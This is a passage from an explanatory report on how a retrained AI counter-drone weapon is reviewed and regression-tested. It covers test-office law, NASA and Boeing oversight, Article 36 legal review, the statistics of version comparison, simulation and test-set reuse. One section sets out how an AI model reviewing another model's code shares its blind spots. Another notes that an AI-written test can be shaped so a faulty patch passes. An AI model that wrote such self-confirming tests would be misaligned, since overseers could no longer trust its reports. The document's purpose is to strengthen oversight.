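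The U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars major programmes from starting operational tests until the office's director has approved the plan in writing, and from entering full production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An unfavourable report does not by itself block production. Computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test, and the contractor's employees may not help conduct one unless they would also support the weapon in combat. The tests are less independent financially, because their funding comes from the weapon programme's own budget.

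A weapon normally reaches full production only once. If its makers then retrain a learned component every month, the production rule does not hold back the new versions. The office can still monitor later tests, but it has lost its strongest means of pressure. The rule might not apply to the counter-drone system at all, since it covers only major programmes and others that the director designates.

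### Evidence from NASA

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best-known success of independent review. One group of engineers in Houston wrote the code, and a second group with its own managers tried to find errors in it. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, and the last 11 versions had 17 in total. The first group found about 85% of its errors before formal testing began, partly because it did not want the second group to find them. For every error, the engineers also recorded how it got into the code and why earlier checks missed it.

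*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) reports 16 errors in released versions of the shuttle's flight software that could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of them were in code that flew, but the conditions that would have triggered them never arose.

In a 1986 appendix to the report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, wrote that managers had accepted slightly worse results from the shuttle's booster rockets and main engines after each successful flight. He found no such "process of gradually fooling oneself while degrading standards" in the shuttle's software. The software's good record had led to a proposal to cut its elaborate tests, which he warned against because even a small change to one part could cause errors in another.

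This is encouraging evidence about drift, but there was no shuttle programme without the independent group to compare it with. The engineers also had generous funding, stable requirements and months to make each change, so the low error rate may be due as much to these as to the group's independence.

Few controlled comparisons exist, and their results disagree. *Evaluation of an Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Methodology for Flight Dynamics* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1985) studied two projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that used independent reviewers, and compared them with similar earlier projects. Costs rose, but the delivered software was not measurably more reliable. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) compared two teams developing the same software, one with independent reviewers and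 one without. The team with reviewers found faults earlier, took less time to remove them and produced a more robust program.

With so few projects, the skill of individual programmers could explain either result. Goddard's software ran on the ground and was fairly small, so outsiders may have had less to find. The second result makes sense because a wrong requirement is easy to correct before anyone has written code for it. Reviewers of the counter-drone system would miss this benefit if they saw only finished retrainings, so they should see the labelling rules and the training plan before the makers train the model.

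### Independent programmers make similar mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well having people work separately protects against shared errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, working separately from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers ran all the programs on one million randomly generated inputs.

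Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On some inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had not copied from one another. Many of their mistakes looked different in the code, but they tended to go wrong in the same difficult places, such as calculations with three points that lie almost on a straight line. An experiment with students and a single problem cannot show how large the effect is in industry. But *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) also found more shared failures than would be expected by chance among 20 programs for an aircraft sensor system.

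### One AI model reviewing another's code

A team that uses one AI model to write patches may want a second model to review them, because that is fast and cheap. The second model at least counts as a different reviewer. DO-178C allows a tool to take the place of a human verifier, but engineers who rely on a tool without checking its output generally have to qualify it first by showing that it works dependably. For American weapons, a person must still approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

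Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to doubt that the second model adds as much protection as its test scores suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that learned from much the same text may well overlook the same faults in code, although reviewing code is different from answering questions.

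Suppose a coding model leaves 20 faults in the tracking software over a year, and a reviewing model catches 90% of the faults that testers plant in sample programs. At that rate, the reviewing model would miss two of the 20. But the planted faults are the kind that people make. If the reviewing model catches only half of the faults that the coding model typically makes, it will miss ten. The team should therefore test the reviewing model on real faults that the coding model made and someone discovered later.

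The Shuttle and NASA evidence suggests other precautions. The reviewing model should receive the requirements as well as the changed lines, since code can correctly implement a wrong requirement. It should examine the code before seeing the coding model's explanation, because a plausible explanation can bias the review. The team should record every fault that both models missed. An update to either model may change which faults it misses, so the team has to repeat the measurement after each update. A human reviewer, ordinary tests and mathematical proofs of small critical functions would probably add more protection than a third model, because they fail in different ways from a language model.

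### How Boeing came to employ its own reviewers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every detail of an airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf. Under an older arrangement, the agency appointed these people individually, and they dealt directly with the FAA. In 2009 Boeing began working under a newer arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company chose and managed the reviewers and the FAA supervised their unit as a whole. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a unit of some 1,500 people.

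The inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016. Each transfer could be reasonable, since regulators normally delegate more as they gain confidence in an applicant. But Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds that year.

According to a 2020 House of Representatives committee report, 39% of the Boeing reviewers who answered an internal survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey shows why separate management matters even when reviewers are competent and legally represent the regulator, though it cannot establish that pressure caused the failure to reassess MCAS.

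The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, reversed part of this. The FAA now approves each new member of Boeing's unit, and anyone who interferes with a member's work risks a civil penalty. The FAA also assigns advisers to the unit's members, so members can reach the agency without going through a Boeing manager. Before it delegates review of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions behind the feature, including those about how pilots will react.

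In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against reviewers but did not eliminate them, because the company still influenced reviewers' salaries and the order in which they would be laid off. In September 2025, the FAA again let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates, which cover individual aircraft rather than designs, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issue them in alternate weeks. Alternating the work is useful because it lets a regulator compare its own findings with the company's and notice if they begin to differ.

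### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The order cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, and it estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who attributed the order at least partly to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defence project.

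The size of the cut depends on which starting count is used. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, while the posts listed in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* add up to 89. A defence official counted 82 civilians in the office at the time. All three counts fell to about 30, and by January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45. The land warfare group, which would probably handle a ground-based counter-drone system, recovered less than the office as a whole. It had 19 posts before the order, four after it and five in January.

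The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole decline. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

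GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes oversaw weapons outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case where this had happened.

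The reorganisation also removed the senior deputy director posts, a less obvious loss that may matter more for drift. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers quote GAO's finding that these deputies had kept the office's work continuous when directors and administrations changed. Someone who has followed a weapon for eight years may remember that an error rate now considered normal would once have been a reason to delay it.

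Outsiders have also lost access to part of the record. On July 30, 2026, the director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The danger is real, but the reports were also one of the few ways the public could compare the same weapon from year to year. At the end of August, readers still needed a military identity card to open them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

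Congress has tried to rebuild the office's capacity with a 2025 amendment that, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many people it needs. Hegseth defended the trade-off in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a defence against drones are at risk, but his argument holds only if somebody finds the faults soon after the weapon arrives, and the cuts make that harder too.

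### Legal review under Article 36

Technical reviewers establish what a weapon does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". This legal review must begin while the state is studying or developing the weapon, and it is also required when the state buys one from abroad.

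Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answers depend mainly on the rifle and its ammunition, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. The counter-drone system itself classifies objects as hostile or not, so the lawyers also need to know how often it is wrong, about which objects and under what conditions, which they cannot learn from a description of the hardware.

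More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about twenty are publicly known to have a standing review procedure. The United States has not joined, yet it has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Sweden began in the same year and uses a group that includes military, medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. Britain's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes how military lawyers advise at several stages of a purchase. The reviewers normally work for the government that wants the weapon, and Article 36 does not require that government to publish their conclusions. This arrangement is less independent than NASA's, although a military lawyer usually answers to a different chain of command from the programme manager.

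Legal scholars disagree about how much the review should cover. Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) separates a weapon that is unlawful in itself from the unlawful use of a lawful one. On this view, much of the concern about autonomous weapons applies to the commander's decision to use them in a particular place. *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2023) argues that reviewers must also apply targeting rules when the weapon does part of the targeting. This approach fits software better, because a commander can choose the airfield where the weapon is used but cannot correct a model that mistakes light aircraft for drones.

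Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36* (2022) that states should also review software that only helps people decide whom to attack. Otherwise, an analyst's tool that shapes thousands of attacks could go without legal review because it is not a weapon.

### When a software change needs a new legal review

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not explain when an old one becomes new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts weapons modified after passing a review as new in its *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). Applied literally to software, this would require legal review of every patch, even one that only changes the date format on a maintenance screen.

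The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS is narrower. It says states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. That would cover lowering a decision threshold but not changing the date format. It also says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during an operation, without human intervention.

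The word "significant" causes the same difficulty as "substantially" in the Pentagon's rule on repeating its senior review. Suppose the lawyers approved the counter-drone system partly because it misclassified only 3 of the 500 light aircraft in the reference test set as hostile. Each monthly retraining adds one such error or none. No single retraining has a significant impact, so nobody tells the lawyers, and their opinion continues to rest on an outdated figure.

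The lawyers can prevent this by writing the facts they relied on into their opinion as conditions. They might state that the opinion holds as long as the system defends a fixed site, attacks only uncrewed aircraft and wrongly declares at most five of the 500 light aircraft hostile. An engineer can then check each new version against the conditions without legal training. If a version fails any condition, it needs a new legal review, however many small changes led to the failure. Conditions prepared in advance would also help lawyers who have only ten days to review a counter-drone weapon.

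### The UN talks after November 2026

The government experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly beforehand, urged states to keep several parts of the draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit. Others require that weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions, and that they select and engage targets predictably and reliably. These passages are the most relevant to drift, because a weapon can become unpredictable after passing its first test.

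The ICRC also wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule could affect the counter-drone system's target library. A military drone is a military object by nature, but a commercial delivery drone becomes a military object only when somebody arms it. The library's entry for the delivery drone would arguably break the rule, because the system cannot tell an armed one from one carrying a parcel.

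Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules at the treaty's review conference in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "develop" one. The two-year mandate lets the government experts recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

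No treaty currently specifies when a state must repeat the legal review of a retrained weapon. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, and every state must still obey the laws of war when it uses them. But a programme that wants a clear threshold for repeating the review after an update will have to set its own.

### Reviewing one retraining

The makers of the counter-drone system have finished their sixth monthly retraining, which produced model 7. The reviewers are a machine-learning engineer and a safety engineer from a government laboratory, and a military lawyer. None of them answers to the programme manager. The laboratory holds a sealed test set, a second collection of recordings that the makers have never seen. The reviewers work through this agenda.

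| Document | Question | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration records of models 1, 6 and 7 | What has changed since last month, and since the first approval? | An item changed without approval, or the makers tested a different file from the one they want to install |
| List of new training recordings, with labelling rules | Who labelled them, and did any labels come from operators' decisions? | Test recordings are in the training data, or nobody knows where a batch came from |
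| Training settings | Which penalties and rewards changed, and what does each apply to? | The makers cannot explain a change |
| Results of all seven models, by type of object | Has the system become worse at recognising anything since model 1? | False declarations exceed the agreed 1.2%, or those of light aircraft have risen without explanation |
| Results on the sealed test set | Does the model do as well on recordings its makers have not seen? | It does much worse than on the makers' own set |
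| Logs from the bases | Which launches did operators stop, and which hostile drones got through? | Logs are missing, or a wrong launch remains unexplained |
| The legal opinion | Are the facts behind it still true? | A condition has failed and the lawyer has not approved the change |

Refusing an update is less drastic than refusing a new weapon, because the base can usually keep model 6. But this leaves the base exposed if the enemy has found a way past model 6, so the reviewers should also see how many more hostile drones model 7 catches. If they refuse the update, they should state what evidence from the makers would change their decision. If the commander overrules them, the record should include their objection and the commander's name.

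The overall rate of false declarations is 1.08%, well below the limit. Model 7 wrongly declares nine of the 500 light aircraft hostile, up from eight for model 6 and three for model 1. Mistakes with birds fell over the same period, which kept the overall rate low. The reviewers look at the nine pictures and notice that most show small, pale aircraft approaching from the side, a view that became rare in the training data after somebody removed near-identical recordings. They refuse the update until the makers restore those recordings and retrain the model.

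Reviewers who received only models 6 and 7 would have compared eight mistakes with nine. They would probably have approved model 7, because a difference of one is easy to attribute to chance and rejecting every model that makes one more mistake than the last would stop almost all updates. The next month, model 7 would have become the standard for judging model 8.

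## Testing a new version against the old one

If a retrained model makes one more mistake with a light aircraft than the old version did, it may have become worse, or it may have had bad luck with a single recording. To find out, engineers run a regression test, which they repeat on each new version to check whether something that worked has become worse. Once the recordings exist, a computer can score 10,000 of them overnight. These tests are very good at finding large failures but surprisingly bad at finding small ones, mostly because a small increase in mistakes is hard to distinguish from chance.

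### The procedure

Testers start by choosing a test set, which needs enough of every type of object that matters, including rare ones, and both hostile and harmless objects. An early version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a test set with only one kind of case. It asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. The March version answered 98% correctly and the June version 2%. *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out the flaw and tried numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task, and only the default answer had changed. A test set of only birds would mislead testers of the counter-drone system in the same way, because a model that never declared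 anything hostile would get a perfect score.

The testers then set the pass limits before anyone has seen a result. For the counter-drone system, they might require that false declarations stay at or below 1.2% overall, that performance doesn't get clearly worse on any type of object, that the system misses no more hostile drones than before, and that the model still scores each object in time. Limits set after the run are worth little, because people can find a plausible excuse for almost any bad result.

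Next, they run both versions on the same recordings, using the compressed model and the weapon's own computer. They should rerun the old version rather than reuse its earlier score, since the test software or the processor may have changed since then. They list every recording on which the versions disagree, and someone looks at the pictures. Finally, the board releases the new version, rejects it, or releases it with a restriction, such as daylight use only.

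### Why the average is not enough

In the earlier example of two training runs, the models had the same error rate but shared only 60 of their 100 mistakes. Replacing one with the other would remove 40 mistakes and introduce 40 new ones. Machine-learning researchers call each new mistake a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Negative flips are common even when a model improves. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues replaced a small image classifier with a larger one. The error rate fell by more than five percentage points, but roughly 4% of all the test pictures were negative flips, which the old classifier had labelled correctly and the new one got wrong. The researchers reduced the number of flips by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one on pictures the old one had got right.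 This method is worth trying for a weapon, although it prevents flips only on the kinds of picture that appear in the training data.

The flips matter partly because operators learn where a system tends to fail. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI adviser more accurate can still make the person and adviser perform worse as a team, if it introduces errors where the person has learned to trust the adviser. An operator at the air base may know to distrust the counter-drone system about gulls at dusk. If an update fixes that problem but the system starts to mistake the base's own survey drone for an enemy one, the operator's experience won't help and may even do harm.

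### How many recordings a test needs

Comparing the two versions on the reference test set requires no statistics. If the old version made 100 mistakes and the new one makes 110, the new version is worse on those recordings. It is harder to tell whether it would also be worse on the next 10,000 objects of the same kinds, because a different collection of recordings might have favoured the new version.

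Suppose testers want to notice a rise in false declarations from 1.0% to 1.5%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and they want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. If they test each version on its own separate sample, the number of non-hostile recordings for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. The answer is about 6,100 recordings per version. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, it is about 128,000. The difference between the rates is squared in the bottom line, so a rise one-fifth as large needs more than twenty times as many recordings.

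Running both versions on the same recordings reduces the need considerably. A blurred picture that fools both versions tells the testers nothing about which is better, and neither does a clear one that both get right. Only the flips count. If *a* is the share of recordings that only the new version gets wrong, and *b* is the share that only the old one gets wrong, the testers need roughly

n = 6.18 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

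recordings in all. (The 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842.) The table compares the two methods. In the last two columns, the old version makes 100 mistakes per 10,000 recordings, and the new version repeats either 60 or 90 of them.

| Rise in false declarations | Separate samples, for each version | Same recordings, 60 mistakes shared | Same recordings, 90 mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 6,100 | 3,200 | 1,700 |
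| 1.0% to 1.1% | 128,000 | 56,000 | 19,000 |

Fewer unnecessary changes in predictions therefore make a real improvement easier to measure. *Launch and Iterate* (Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about commercial software, where retraining often changes many predictions without improving overall accuracy.

These figures assume that the recordings are independent, which is optimistic. Ten recordings of one gull on one evening carry less information than one recording each of ten gulls. If the recordings come in groups of ten and mistakes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, then 10,000 recordings carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Testers should therefore count birds and flights as well as recordings.

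Testers may see no examples of a rare and serious mistake. If n recordings produce no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of n recordings without a mistake would be about 5%. A perfect score on 500 light aircraft is thus compatible with a rate of 0.6%, or one wrong declaration in every 167. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the makers would need 30,000 light aircraft without a mistake.

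In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same rule to calculate that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. It is also unclear how many of the old miles still count as evidence after a major software update.

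### Which side has to prove its case

A common rule is that a new version passes if it is not "significantly worse" than the old one. This makes weak tests easier to pass, since a team with only 50 recordings will almost never find a significant difference. A safer rule is to require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

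If the new version makes 39 new mistakes and corrects 42 old ones across 10,000 recordings, the makers can be 95% confident that it is at most about 0.12 percentage points worse than the old version. It passes if the allowed margin is 0.2 points. With 500 recordings and the same proportions of new and corrected mistakes, that limit would be about 0.65 points, and the version would fail until the makers collected more recordings, which gives the people who want the release a reason to pay for a better test.

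### Testing the replacement for model 7

After the reviewers rejected model 7, the makers restored the missing recordings of light aircraft and trained model 7b. Testers now compare model 7b with model 6, which is still in service, on the 10,000 non-hostile recordings in the reference test set.

| Type of object | Recordings | Wrong in model 6 | Wrong in model 7b | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
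| Light aircraft | 500 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Friendly drones | 1,500 | 14 | 26 | 13 | 1 |
| Hobbyists' quadcopters | 2,000 | 40 | 36 | 12 | 16 |
| Birds | 6,000 | 45 | 39 | 13 | 19 |
| All | 10,000 | 107 | 104 | 39 | 42 |

The overall rate fell from 1.07% to 1.04%, and the mistakes with light aircraft are back to three, so the board would release model 7b if it looked only at the averages. But 13 of the 14 flips among friendly drones were for the worse. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this bad would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. That is convincing even though the testers looked at four types of object, which made it more likely that at least one would show an odd result by chance.

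Most of the 13 pictures show the base's own survey drone from the front. The makers had restored every deleted recording, including hundreds of near-copies of a hostile drone with the same outline, so the model now treats that outline as strong evidence of an enemy. They keep the recordings of light aircraft, thin out the near-copies and retrain the model. The board stays with model 6 for now.

### The testing clause of Directive 3000.09

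American rules for autonomous weapons used to require regression tests by name. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required a regression test of the software after any change that followed a weapon's initial operational test. Testers had to show that "critical safety features" had not degraded, using automated tools whenever feasible. They also had to identify any new operating states, such as "tracking" or "ready to launch", and any changes in how the weapon moves between them. The May 2017 amendment made only administrative changes and kept this wording.

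The 2023 version of the directive no longer uses the term "regression test". The Department of Defense now tells testers to use the "best-available DoD means and methods" for the same purpose, and gives modelling and simulation as examples of automated tools. It also replaced compulsory integrated tests of each new operating state with "appropriate and tailored" ones, as directed by the head of the Pentagon's operational test office. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers this flexibility important because the technology moves so fast. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also points out that the standard is softer elsewhere in the text, where testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected rather than "ensure" that it does.

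The 2023 wording is probably better for learned components, since a 2012-style regression test of fixed software would miss much of what matters about a retrained model. It also applies the testing rules to every weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it, and adds a requirement to collect data after the initial operational test. But it removes the only phrase that required testers to use a recognised method.

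Both versions of the directive have the same two gaps. Testers need a baseline to show that a feature has not degraded, but the directive doesn't specify whether that baseline is last month's software or the version that officials first approved. It also doesn't define a critical safety feature. The operator's stop button is obviously one, but programme staff could argue that the model's accuracy with light aircraft is a matter of performance, not safety. The rules on operating states don't help, because an ordinary retraining adds no new states. The retrained counter-drone system still tracks an object, declares it hostile and launches, but it does so against different objects.

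### Manual 5000.101 and later guidance

More detailed rules came in December 2024 with the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It separates four kinds of dataset:

- Training data, from which developers train the model. Nobody may use it to judge how the weapon will perform in operation.
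- Validation data, which comes from the same population. Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to adjust training settings.
- Test data, which developers and testers share, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Independent test data, which has no recording in common with the other three and which testers withhold from the developers. It must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include conditions unlike those in the training data.

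The reference test set of the counter-drone system belongs to the third kind, and the government laboratory's sealed set to the fourth. (Outside the Pentagon, engineers often use "validation" for the final check, which causes some confusion.)

The manual fits retrained models much better than the directive does. Testers must allow for possible differences between models trained separately on the same data, and for the effects of compressing a model. They must state in their plans when and how often developers retrain, what regression tests follow, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. They must automate regression tests as far as possible. The methods the manual recommends include differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same inputs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. Listing the flips between two versions is a simple form of this.

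The independent set should grow over time, but this can make comparisons between versions misleading. If the laboratory adds 2,000 difficult recordings in June, the June model could score lower than the May model did, even if it is just as good. Running the archived May model on the enlarged set too makes the scores comparable.

The manual sets no required sample size, margin or pass limit. It also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion is fair, because there is no agreed way to test such systems, but it leaves an analyst's tool built on a language model, or a drone that learned its manoeuvres by trial and error, outside the Pentagon's most specific rules for testing AI in operation. Other testing requirements still apply to these systems.

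Two guidebooks have followed, though neither replaces the manual. Both cover developmental testing, which comes before operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is dated February 27, 2025, in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed that September. It recommends continuous testing, adversarial testing and further tests after the military has accepted a system, and warns that components whose workings nobody can inspect lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it does not cover the analyst's tool either.

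Newer, unpublished rules may exist. In Memorandum 11, the White House gave defense and intelligence officials until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for keeping systems reliable in service. These methods are to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a plan to establish an AI test range.

The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction connects operational evaluations with the automated pipelines that build and release software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. A programme could then run its regression tests automatically on every new build. MeriTalk reports that tests written by AI must go through much the same review as tests written by people. This rule is useful because a language model that misinterprets a requirement may generate a faulty patch and then a test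 that the patch passes.

### Simulation

Testers can use simulation to test how the whole system would behave in an attack that has never happened, since there are no recordings of one. For example, they can simulate forty drones arriving while a light aircraft strays into the zone, and vary the wind, the light and the aircraft's path as often as they like.

Choosing the scenarios is difficult because nearly all ordinary ones are uneventful. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the worst moments. After correcting for how rare such manoeuvres are in normal traffic, they could estimate the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated driving. The correction requires knowing how often real drivers make these manoeuvres.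 Nobody has comparable figures for how often an enemy will try a new tactic, so in a weapon's simulation the method can find weaknesses but can't give a trustworthy failure rate.

Simulators can also give different results on repeated runs of the same scenario. Many driving simulators use video-game engines, in which the order of calculations depends partly on how busy the computer is. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) examined five test setups on two widely used simulators and found that such inconsistency was common. Classifiers trained for the study to predict unreliable tests from a single run scored 82% to 96% on F1 in three setups. F1 combines the share of unreliable tests that a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

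Testers can mistake chance for a difference between versions if they run each scenario only once. Suppose the old and new versions of the counter-drone system both launch at the light aircraft in 30% of runs of a certain scenario. If testers run each version once, there is a 21% chance that the old one passes and the new one fails. Among 200 such scenarios, about 42 would look like new faults and another 42 like improvements. Testers therefore have to run each scenario many times with each version and compare the failure rates. They also have to keep the simulator under configuration control, as Manual 5000.101 requires, because an update to the simulator can look like a change in the weapon.

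Different simulators may also give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2021) compared two commercial simulators by running the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in each. Both revealed weaknesses in the system, but they differed noticeably in which scenarios ended in a safety violation and in how the cars and pedestrians moved.

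The gap between a simulator and the field is the hardest of these problems to measure. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few studies to repeat simulated tests with a real car on a track. The track results matched the simulation for 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. These percentages are rough because there were few track runs, but about one in fifteen scenarios that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, which is far too many if simulation is the only evidence for a release.

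The makers of the counter-drone system can measure the gap between their simulator and reality by simulating flights they have also recorded and comparing the model's scores on the two. If real gulls score 0.3 on average and simulated ones 0.1, the simulated gulls are too easy. The simulator may still be good enough to test launch timing, which doesn't depend on how feathers look.

### How test sets wear out

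A test set becomes less informative each time someone uses its results to make a choice. Suppose the makers train 20 models every month and submit the one that scores best on the reference test set. All 20 have a true false-declaration rate of 1.0%, and about 40 of each model's 100 expected mistakes depend on the luck of that training run. The best of the 20 will typically make about 88 mistakes, so the makers will report a rate of 0.88% in good faith, although the true rate is still 1.0%.

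Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). They generated data with random labels, so no method could do better than 50%. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the same test set while choosing variables could still get an apparent accuracy of about 63%.

In practice, the damage is often smaller. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image collections (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy on ImageNet, the larger collection, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old set were generally still the best on the new one. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little harm. For a weapon this is only partly reassuring, because an official who had approved one of the models for its absolute error rate would have been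 badly misled by a modest change in the pictures.

A test set also becomes less useful as engineers study it. Once they have looked at the 13 pictures of the survey drone and adjusted the training data to correct the errors, a good result on those pictures no longer shows much about other drones. They can slow this loss by keeping the sealed set for final decisions, counting how often anyone uses it, and letting the laboratory report only a pass or a fail on each limit. When the laboratory replaces the set, it should run the archived models on the new one so that old and new versions can still be compared.

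### Systems that recognise a test

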